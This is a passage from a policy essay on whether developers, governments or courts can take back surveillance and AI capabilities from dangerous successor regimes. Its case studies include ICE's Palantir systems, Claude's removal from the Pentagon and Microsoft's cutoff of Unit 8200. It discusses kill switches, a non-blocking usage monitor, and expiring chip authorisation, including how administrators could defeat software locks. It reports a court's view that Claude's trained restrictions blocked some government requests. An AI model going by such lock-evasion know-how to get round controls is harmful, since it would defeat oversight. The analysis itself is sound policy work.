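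Control has passed by election three times since then. During Trump's first term, ICE used the system in an operation against people who had taken in children who crossed the border alone, many of them the children's relatives. The Biden administration renewed the contract in 2022, for up to about $96 million over five years. In April 2025 ICE added about $30 million for a new set of functions called ImmigrationOS, meant to help officials choose whom to deport, track people who left the country voluntarily, and follow each case from identification to removal. ICE did not invite other bids, arguing that Palantir already understood its data and was the only company that could deliver in time, with a prototype due that September.

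Software that the Obama administration bought mainly to investigate criminals became the base for software to select people for removal, many of whom had no criminal record. This changed the emphasis and scale of the software's use, but one could fairly object that it was hardly function creep, since deportation has always been part of ICE's lawful work and the agency had planned from the start for some deportation officers to use the original system.

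Contract records are unusually strong evidence of persistence, since they show that ICE kept the same supplier through four presidential terms, under three presidents and both parties. They also support the path dependence already visible in Maven, because each administration's purchase became the next one's reason not to look elsewhere. The records cannot show how many more people ICE deported because of the software. In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about $75 billion extra, much of it for detention and new officers, which would have increased arrests with almost any software.

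### Function creep and seizure

The Taliban inherited databases whose operators had fled, hidden or lost access, and a contractor refused to help them. An elected successor faces more constraints on its conduct, but it usually inherits a more complete capability because everything is still in working order. Palantir upgraded ICE's system for the Trump administration as it would for any commercial customer, and IRS staff ran the address searches on the agency's own computers.

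The Dutch registers were so dangerous because the occupiers had no parliament or independent court to stop them and kept Lentz, the mayors and the municipal clerks in their posts. In May 1941 a German official reported with satisfaction that the municipalities and the inspectorate had been loyal and taken great trouble. Tammes found no municipality that had sabotaged the registration. A supplier concerned about seizure should therefore ask both whether the data would survive and whether the staff would keep working for a usurper.

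The remedies differ too. An American taxpayer whose address the IRS gave away could sue under the 1976 statute, before a judge the president could not dismiss. A resident of Naypyidaw had no such recourse after 13 February 2021. Precise statutes and public records of use are sensible protections against function creep under an elected government. After a seizure, about the only protections that still work are those put in place beforehand, such as never collecting records of people's religion or profession.

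### Similar features in democracies and autocracies

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, chosen to cover different kinds of government and because each had enough public documentation in English. They looked at whether dangerous features appeared only in systems that autocracies had built, and found no such difference. If there were one, a usurper would have to rebuild whatever a democracy left behind.

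| System | Country and type of government | Purpose | Example of what the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Reading number plates for police and private customers | Police could give vague reasons for a search, so audits revealed little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects in public places | Operators had wide discretion over when to use them |
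| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | In testing, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP | China, closed autocracy | Policing in Xinjiang | It combined medical, utility and location records on Uyghurs |
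| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Paying metro fares by face scan | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests |

The researchers traced each system through ten stages: ideation, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that enabled any of six authoritarian practices: expanded coercion, weaker accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, control of information, repression before any offence, and the exclusion of particular groups.

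They found that the features "do not map neatly to regime type", although they had expected them to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies. Linked databases, for example, appeared in Moscow and Xinjiang but also in American policing, where Flock's cameras work with national police databases. Weak human checks appeared in Israeli and American systems. The features also did not depend on advanced AI. In Xinjiang, sophisticated cameras fed a system that used fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain.

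The study cannot show that the six systems do equal harm. It counted a feature as present however severe its effects, from inconveniencing a motorist to helping put someone in a camp, and the researchers warn against generalising from so few and such different cases. They also looked first for features that enable abuse and left those that might prevent it for later work, so an effective court or a free press would hardly have affected the results. None of the six systems passed between a democracy and an autocracy during the study.

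The finding is still somewhat useful for the argument about successors. It suggests that democracies' surveillance systems already have much of what an authoritarian government would want, and that courts, laws and habits account for much of the difference in how the systems are used. Sania and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that a government may repurpose a system after delivery. They also advise building in technical resistance to misuse, because users in several cases had ignored or got round the procedural safeguards. Of the six systems, only SlimmeCheck is known to have been formally dismantled.

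### The databases nobody remembers

All this evidence is seriously skewed toward systems that were misused. People write about the Dutch registers because of what the Germans did with them, but hardly anyone writes about a land registry that kept recording ownership through three changes of government.

Suppose successors abuse 1% of the databases they inherit, historians and journalists document 90% of the abused ones, and they document one in a thousand of the rest. The share of abuses among the documented cases is then

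0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%

In this example, a reader of the documented cases would conclude that abuse was normal, though it was rare. The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have counted how many inherited databases have never been abused. But the documented cases must overstate how common abuse is, and they could easily overstate it by this much.

Even the notorious systems have many harmless uses. McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that the e-Tazkira system had issued 18.3 million identity cards by October 2026. The main complaint among the millions of Afghans returning from abroad is that the cards are too expensive and too hard to get. The Dutch kept their system of individual cards for decades after the war.

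Secrecy biases the record the other way, by hiding abuses. The public learned of Stellarwind only because people leaked it, and there may be similar programmes that nobody has leaked. The Taliban have deterred journalists and victims' families from reporting killings. Unreported abuses make the true rate of abuse harder to estimate, but they seem unlikely to outnumber all the tax offices, pension funds and vehicle registries that have passed to new governments without incident.

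A developer worried about dangerous successors needs to know how often a *hostile* government uses what it inherits, so peaceful handovers, such as one in Denmark, should be left out of the comparison. The German occupiers, the Taliban and the junta all made some use of inherited systems against people they considered enemies, but these three are also famous cases. Tammes did better than most by including places where no registration took place, and his results were much less dramatic than the Dutch case alone would suggest. Case studies can show that abuse of inherited systems happens and how it works, but they can't supply the probability that a developer would need to calculate an expected harm.

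### How far the older cases apply to AI

No successor in the five cases inherited a frontier model. The Germans inherited paper cards, and the Taliban inherited fingerprint databases. ICE's system is closest to the capability that developers now sell, though for most of its history it linked records for human investigators to read.

The lessons about data carry over best to AI, because an AI system in government uses the same kinds of records. In some respects AI would make those records more dangerous. Lentz told the occupiers in 1940 that tracing everyone's grandparents through the old registers would take years. A model that could read scanned registers and link families across them might have done most of that work in days, and the occupiers would not have needed anyone to come forward. The deputy commander who registered as a farmer might not have deceived a system that compared his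 identity card with his bank payments, telephone contacts and old photographs.

The lessons about finding and seizing people apply less well to AI. The SS officer in charge of the round-up in Rome in October 1943 had lists of names and a map, but his men still had to go to people's homes to arrest them. Rumours had been circulating for days, and many Jews had left or gone into hiding. AI can shorten the search and might predict where people would hide, but for now a regime still needs thousands of willing police to make thousands of arrests.

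AI systems may also be more fragile than earlier systems, since a platform like Maven needs its engineers, while a card index needs only a clerk and dry storage. But the simple rules used in Xinjiang show that a repressive government can do a great deal with poor software if it has good data. The older cases therefore support more caution about collecting and linking records than about supplying a model on its own.

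## Whether the developer can take a capability back

A developer could worry less about a client's successors if it could withdraw its model when a dangerous government took over. It could attempt this in several ways, but most work only while the developer, or a cloud company willing to help it, controls the computers running the model.

| Means | Model on the developer's own servers | Copy on a classified network |
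|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Works within minutes | The developer has no connection to cut |
| Letting a licence expire | Works, because the developer can close the account the same day | Ends the right to use the model, but the model still runs |
| Withholding updates and engineers | Rarely needed | Works slowly, as the copy falls behind and faults go unrepaired |
| Terminating the contract | Works, unless the government can compel the developer to continue | Ends new deliveries and support |
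| Software or chips that stop without renewed authorisation | Rarely needed | Could work, if the government accepted them and could not disable them |

An expired licence gives a developer less power over a government than over a company. A court can order a company to stop using software it has no right to use, but when the US federal government uses a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can generally sue only for money. A developer might therefore win compensation from a hostile administration while the administration kept using the model.

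Withholding parts and engineers is an old method in the arms trade. The United States delivered 79 F-14 fighters to the Shah of Iran, then cut off spare parts after the 1979 revolution left the aircraft with a hostile government. Iran had to ground many and strip some for parts, but it kept others flying for more than 40 years. An old AI model should be easier to keep running than an old fighter, because the weights don't wear out and a government can buy ordinary computer parts from many suppliers.

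### How Claude left the Pentagon

The best-documented case of a frontier model leaving a government is Claude's removal from the Pentagon's systems in 2026, although the government, rather than the developer, wanted it removed. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude, and the company refused to drop its exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the exclusions.

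On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies already using it six months to do so. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier, so the threats went untested. But a developer that had tried to withdraw the same day for reasons of conscience would have been defying the president.

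Several civilian agencies removed Claude within days, because they only had to block access to an online service. The government's personnel office did so immediately, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of the following week. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer instructed the military to remove it within 180 days, by 1 September.

On 22 April Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed, as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. According to evidence in the California case, Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a finished model once it has handed it to the Pentagon or a contractor. To provide an update, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone can use it.

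Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude either. The government version of the model includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two exclusions therefore existed only in the contract. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance in breach of the contract, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a leak, if at all. A supplier that is unlikely to see abuse cannot rely on a plan to withdraw at the first sign of it.

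Replacing Claude took longer than the orders allowed. A Pentagon official had already conceded in February that a quick replacement would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). WDEZ carried a report that the military was still using Claude after the blacklisting and that replacing it would be expensive. But rivals were ready to take the work. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to any lawful use of their models, and that xAI received approval for classified settings in the same week as Trump's order.

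Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted him as saying that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In early October, about seven months after Trump's order and five weeks after the late-August target, the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

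The BBC's reporting conflicts with Michael's account of Maven. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had used Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence. According to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026), the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for data analysis in the last week of September. Both accounts could be partly true if Palantir connected the new models months earlier and some units kept using Claude. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition, and the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to say when Maven's users stopped using Claude.

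Removing the supplier in this episode took seven months, even though the customer wanted the removal, the supplier cooperated and replacements were available. The military kept its capability throughout. Maven's users now have models from OpenAI and xAI, and Michael said that they much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael was not a neutral judge, but even if the new models were somewhat worse, the military still had the records, the pipelines and the platform.

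The case also reveals little about what happens when a developer withdraws against a government's wishes. If the Pentagon had wanted to keep Claude, it could have continued running the copy it had. That it needed seven months to stop using the model suggests it would have wanted to, because losing Claude overnight would have disrupted work during a war with Iran. Governments have more reason to stop a supplier from leaving as its model becomes more useful.

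### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft withdrew services from an unwilling customer, and could do so because it owned the computers. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping service, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired a law firm to investigate.

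On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

Microsoft's clawback only partly succeeded. The company took seven weeks to act, and the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could cut off access to its own computers but not to the recordings, which were the part of the capability that nobody could have collected again.

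Microsoft also relied on journalists to learn how its technology was being used. Its earlier review, announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In the later review, it examined its own business records, not the customer's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. A cloud company that keeps this promise may know how much storage a government rents but almost nothing about what the government keeps there.

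Microsoft's decision was easier than it would be for most AI developers working with their own government. Israel had no practical way to order an American company to keep serving it from a Dutch data centre, and the US government did not step in to make Microsoft continue. Anthropic's customer in February 2026, by contrast, could threaten it with criminal penalties.

### NSO Group

NSO Group has much longer experience of cutting off governments. Its main product is Pegasus, spyware that takes over a target's phone. Customers run Pegasus themselves, but they depend on NSO to maintain it and to find new ways into phones as Apple and Google close the old ones. NSO can therefore seriously weaken a customer's capability just by stopping work, and can do so much faster than an AI developer whose finished model is on a classified network.

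NSO says it scores countries before selling to them. In its first transparency report, in 2021, it said it would not sell to 55 countries and had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue. These are the company's own figures, and it does not usually name the customers. If the figures are accurate, though, NSO has enforced at least some of its terms even when doing so lost it substantial revenue.

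Saudi Arabia is the best-known case of a suspension that did not last. The *New York Times* reported that NSO cut off the country in 2018, after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and restored the service the following year under new owners. In 2020 the Israeli export licence for the Saudi system expired, and Israel's defence ministry at first refused to renew it because of Saudi abuses. NSO could not maintain the system without the licence, and it began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then called Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, whose office told the ministry to solve the problem.

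When an expiring licence lapsed, the capability soon decayed and the abusive client had to ask for it back, as the licence's designers would have wanted. The licence failed as a safeguard because the person who could renew it wanted something from the client. Israel was then building diplomatic ties with Gulf states and wanted to fly over Saudi territory. A developer that plans to rely on renewals should ask who decides on them and what that person might accept in exchange.

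NSO's record in Europe is closer to the case of a democracy that declines. The company told a European Parliament inquiry in 2022 that it had sold Pegasus in 14 EU countries and had ended its contracts with two of them. It did not name them, but most observers assumed they were Poland and Hungary. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found that somebody repeatedly hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, a Polish senator, while he was running the main opposition party's 2019 election campaign. If Poland was one of the two, NSO acted about two years after the election. Taking the tool back cannot undo that kind of harm, since Brejza's party lost and nobody can know whether the spying contributed.

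Poland would also have looked like a reasonable customer under most vetting schemes, because it was a member of the European Union and held regular elections. The government's treatment of the courts could have given Poland a low score on one of NSO's measures, but high scores on others could easily have outweighed it.

### Why control became a liability

A developer could try to avoid these failures by keeping more control over its model. In the United States, the courts' treatment of Anthropic has made this legally dangerous. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so it brought two cases, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit.

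The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Michael described this as reasonably likely in a sworn statement on 17 March. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it had no access to the deployed models, he wrote only about the risk from future updates. By summer, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might "poison" a new version. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company was no more able to sabotage its product than many other defence software suppliers.

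The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude a supplier to reduce supply-chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as such a risk. He relied on the facts that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, that those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a particular overseas operation. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure the model would perform when needed.

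The wording of the two laws may explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. An American company negotiating openly over a contract is certainly a person but is hard to describe as an adversary.

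There is a reasonable military argument behind the ruling. Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may refuse the government's business, but that it creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a rescue has to know that the software will work. Under a worse president, much the same officer would be planning an unlawful operation, and a supplier can't make its model dependable for the rescue but unreliable for the unlawful operation unless the model itself can distinguish them.

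The ruling also affects clawback for developers other than Anthropic. Anthropic lost even though it had no remote control over Claude. A developer that kept a switch to stop its model from outside would be in a much weaker position, because such a switch is almost exactly what the 2018 law describes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

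Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, filed a brief in October asking the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) quotes their warning that the ruling would let "this and future administrations" penalise any contractor they disliked. The officials noted that Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole jurisdiction over such designations, so no other court of appeals can disagree. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

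Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory would protect Anthropic from the designation but would not give the company a way to withdraw a model, and the Pentagon could still prefer suppliers that ask for no control.

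### An irrevocable licence

The government has also tried to settle this in advance through its contracts. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. It would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use a supplier's AI system and ownership of any customised versions. GSA issued a revised draft in June.

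An irrevocable licence would make little difference on a classified network, where the developer has no means of ending access. It would matter more for models that the developer hosts. The developer would still have the technical means to close an agency's account because of abuse, but doing so would break the contract, and the agency could sue. If Microsoft had promised Unit 8200 permanent access, its lawyers would have given very different advice in September 2025.

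A developer that lets an agency own customised versions of its model gives up less than it seems. A customised model is usually the original weights with some adjustments, which are of little use on their own. But the agency would also own the examples and instructions used to make those adjustments, and could take them to another supplier. A successor government would then inherit the right to rebuild the capability elsewhere, and the first developer's refusal would mainly delay it.

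A responsible government has ordinary reasons to want terms like these, since no agency wants to build a tax service or a hospital system on software that a company can withdraw because it dislikes a policy. But the same terms protect whoever holds office, and a contract that runs for several years may protect a later government that the developer never dealt with.

### Chips that need permission to run

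Authorisation that expires is the only means in the table that might work on a classified network. In the simplest version, which uses software, the developer encrypts the weights and supplies a key that works until a certain date, after which somebody must bring in a new one. But the government's own administrators control the machines, so they could set back the clock, or copy the weights from the computer's memory while the model was running, unless the hardware was built to prevent it.

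A limit built into the chip would be stronger. In 2024 the researcher James Petrie proposed a design for enforcing export controls in which each chip counts the computing it does and can check a digital signature. The licensing body issues a signed file that allows one particular chip to do a fixed amount of computing. A technician can bring the file in on a disc, so the chip never needs an internet connection. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new file.

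Shorter allowances limit a usurper more but put a legitimate army at greater risk. If each allowance lasts L months and a usurper is equally likely to seize power at any point in that period, the usurper can use the chips for L/2 months on average before they stop. With six-month allowances that is three months, which would have covered the deadliest weeks of the crackdown on protesters after Myanmar's coup. Monthly allowances would cut the average to about two weeks, but they would also require six times as many renewals, and at each one a lost courier or a dispute with the supplier could disable a legitimate army's computers during a war.

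A government with good laboratories might also defeat the lock. It would have the chips and could spend years looking for a flaw, and it would need only one that worked on every chip of the same design. The lock is therefore more promising against a junta with few engineers than against the United States or China.

Customers dislike kill switches even when the supplier has not adopted them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over suspected back doors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states would try to use them. This objection is serious, because a switch that can disable a democracy's military computers would be among the most valuable targets for that country's enemies.

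Whoever issued the renewals would also need to be safe from coercion by the successor government. An American developer could refuse to renew a foreign junta's chips, as long as the US government did not want a favour from the junta. It would find it harder to refuse an American president, who might use the penalties that Trump threatened in February to force it to renew. Expiring chips could fill the gap in Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, since a member that abandoned its safeguards would lose its computing power at the next renewal. But American companies design most of the advanced chips, so the United States would probably control the renewals, and none of the other members could cut off its computing power.

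## Whether a later government, legislature or court can take it back

If the developer can't withdraw a capability, some part of the state might still remove it, but a new government may have little motive to do so. A party that campaigned against a surveillance system gains the use of it on taking office and, at least until the next election, no longer has to fear that its opponents will use the system against it.

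American presidents of both parties have come to want powers they once criticised. As a senator, Barack Obama objected to the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance. As president, he continued the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records and proposed ending it only after Snowden revealed it. Donald Trump, then a candidate, urged Congress in April 2024 to "kill" the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Two years later, his administration asked Congress to extend Section 702 of that act without changes, CyberScoop reported.

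They may have been sincere both times. A new president starts to see what the system produces. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, by the government's account, Section 702 supplies information for over 60% of the president's daily briefing. Voters would also blame a president who dismantled a system shortly before a terrorist attack, while abuse of the system might never come to light.

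### Political insurance

Some politicians do limit the state's power while they control it. Tom Ginsburg, a law professor, offered an explanation for one such case, the creation of courts that can overrule the government. The people who draft a constitution do not know whether they will win the next election. A strong court will obstruct them if they win and protect them if they lose, so Ginsburg (2002), in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, compares it to insurance. Drafters will want such a court if

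probability of losing × cost of losing > cost of living with the court

Ginsburg tested this on 18 countries, using data from Eastern Europe. Drafters tended to create independent and powerful courts where politics was divided or deadlocked, and weaker ones where a single party dominated. A rival theory, that courts exist to reassure small parties that a large one will keep its promises, predicts the opposite. The sample is small, though, and the countries had much else in common.

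Rui de Figueiredo, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to government agencies. He built on work by Terry Moe, who had argued that a group in power protects its programmes from later governments by writing detailed rules into statute, though these rules also constrain the group itself. In de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), two groups repeatedly win office at random, and each can wreck the other's programmes or leave them alone. If one group nearly always wins, only the weaker one accepts such constraints to protect its programmes, during its rare spells in office. If either could win, the two may find it easier to cooperate, since each will eventually need the other to leave its programmes alone.

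The same calculation can be made for dismantling a surveillance system. Let q be a government's chance of losing the next election, b the system's benefit to the government over another term, and h the harm that its opponents could do to it with the system. A purely self-interested government would dismantle the system just before the election if

qh > (1 − q)b

If the harm is twice the benefit, the government should dismantle the system once its chance of losing exceeds one in three. But suppose its opponents would finish a replacement a quarter of the way through their term, while the government would keep its promise not to rebuild. Dismantling would then prevent only a quarter of the harm, and the chance of losing would have to exceed two in three to justify it. Anything that makes a system easier to rebuild therefore weakens the government's reason to dismantle it.

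A leader who does not intend to leave office has no use for this insurance. Ginsburg writes, "Autocrats have no need for judicial review." *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter on the origins of judicial independence, argues that in countries between democracy and autocracy, political competition makes courts less independent, because weak incumbents need obedient judges more than strong ones do. A weak incumbent in such a country would probably become less willing to give up a surveillance system as defeat came closer. The insurance theory therefore gives the most reason to expect governments to remove such systems in secure democracies, where the danger is smallest.

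The theory also works less well in parliamentary systems. De Figueiredo reports Moe's point that a statute offers little protection there because the next majority can easily repeal it. A British government that wants to stop its successors from using a database therefore has more reason to destroy it.

### Britain's identity register

Tony Blair's Labour government passed a law in 2006 to create identity cards and a National Identity Register, which would hold the fingerprints and personal details of millions of people. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both opposed the scheme, formed a coalition after the May 2010 election. Their act abolishing the scheme became law on 21 December. By 10 February 2011 contractors had wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 back-up tapes, following the NSA's standards for destroying data, according to the Home Office's *National identity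 register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history*.

The act set a deadline for destroying the data, and a minister had to account for it in public. In *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* (Green, 2011), the immigration minister told Parliament that he was placing the contractors' certificates of destruction in its library. Shutting down the systems and destroying the data had cost about £375,000, and ending or changing the suppliers' contracts had cost £2.25 million.

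The coalition gave up very little. The register held the details of only 15,000 people, so no police force or ministry can have relied on it much. The Home Office expected to save about £86 million over four years. The government kept biometric permits for foreign residents, a related scheme that it found useful. Green still supported the permits, as SecureIDNews reported in *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011).

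In September 2025 another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, revived the idea when he announced a national digital ID to curb illegal migration. It would have cost a projected £1.8 billion over three years, and nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). Andy Burnham, also Labour, dropped the plan as he took over in July 2026. His spokesperson said the time and resources would go to needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026).

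Starmer could still propose a new register after the coalition destroyed the first one. But he had to start from nothing and in public, and opponents had ten months to defeat the scheme before it held anyone's data. If the coalition had only switched the old register off, he could have started with the data on its disks.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their dismantling in February 1990, the month he released Nelson Mandela and legalised the African National Congress (ANC). The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993, a year before the first election in which all adults could vote. By then, engineers had melted down the uranium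 cores and destroyed many of the designs. International inspectors compared production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

De Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose because the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and that keeping them would have left South Africa isolated. Others suspected that the white government did not want a black-led government to inherit the bomb. The timing fits both accounts, since the foreign threat faded in the same months that majority rule became likely. De Klerk could have had both motives.

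If the suspicion is right, this is a very pure case of political insurance. A government that had denied most of its people the vote disarmed the state shortly before those people could choose its leaders. Incumbents remove capabilities from the successors they fear, and those successors may be better than the incumbents. A developer therefore cannot assume that political insurance will protect the public.

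South Africa kept the enriched uranium and many of the scientists, so it could in principle build a bomb again. But it would have to do so under inspection, or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and alarm its neighbours. This makes the treaty a stronger barrier than the loss of the designs.

### Programmes that Congress ended

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Total Information Awareness in 2002. The program would search linked government and commercial records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for patterns that might reveal terrorists. It caused an outcry, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding and closed the office that ran it.

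But Congress made an exception for certain tools, described in a classified annex, as long as agencies used them for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's main components had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters and continued under new names. The public plan to search Americans' records had ended, but much of the software survived where fewer legislators could see it. *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that Congress has repeatedly made clear that bulk collection of Americans' data is unacceptable. This is a fair account of Congress's declared position, but the agencies did not necessarily stop everything Congress rejected.

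Congress was more successful in ending the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Under secret court orders, the agency had been collecting the phone numbers, times and lengths, but not the content, of a vast number of American calls. Snowden revealed this in June 2013. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the collection, and the following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it in late November. After that, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those of a suspect's contacts and their contacts.

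Under the reformed programme, the NSA still received more than 500 million call records in 2017, from orders covering about 40 targets. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the programme, because companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It stopped using the programme in early 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in March 2020. The privacy board found that the NSA had spent about $100 million on the programme, which had led to one significant investigation.

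The end of the telephone programme is weak evidence that a legislature can take back something an agency values, because by 2019 the NSA did not much want the programme. The companies also still keep call records for their own business, so a future government would need only a new law, or a favourable reading of an existing one, to obtain them.

### Section 702 after its expiry date

Section 702 is a harder test because the agencies strongly want to keep it. Its sunset clause makes it easier to end, since either chamber of Congress can let it expire by declining to renew it. Without that clause, repealing it against the president's wishes would normally require two-thirds of both chambers.

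In spring 2026 Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. On 11 June the House voted down another, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since its passage in 2008 (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026).

Part of the reason was a change in who would hold the power. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to temporarily lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Democratic support for the law then collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Many Democrats had apparently been willing to give the power to an office but not to Pulte. EFF replied that the potential for abuse was "not limited to one individual or one administration", which is the argument about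 successors applied to a statute.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The special court had approved a year of collection in March 2026, and orders already in force at the lapse remain valid until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Companies must still hand over communications, but can challenge an order before the special court. In 2008 that court held that orders under an earlier surveillance law remained in force after the law ended, because Congress had included similar wording to preserve them.

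If nothing changes by March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Covering them all would take almost a thousand applications a day for a year, and many of the targets would not meet the standard. The sunset clause therefore lets Congress end most of the programme, though nine months late.

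A president might try to continue the surveillance despite the lapse. A week beforehand, the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. There is a precedent in Stellarwind, which began with a presidential authorisation.

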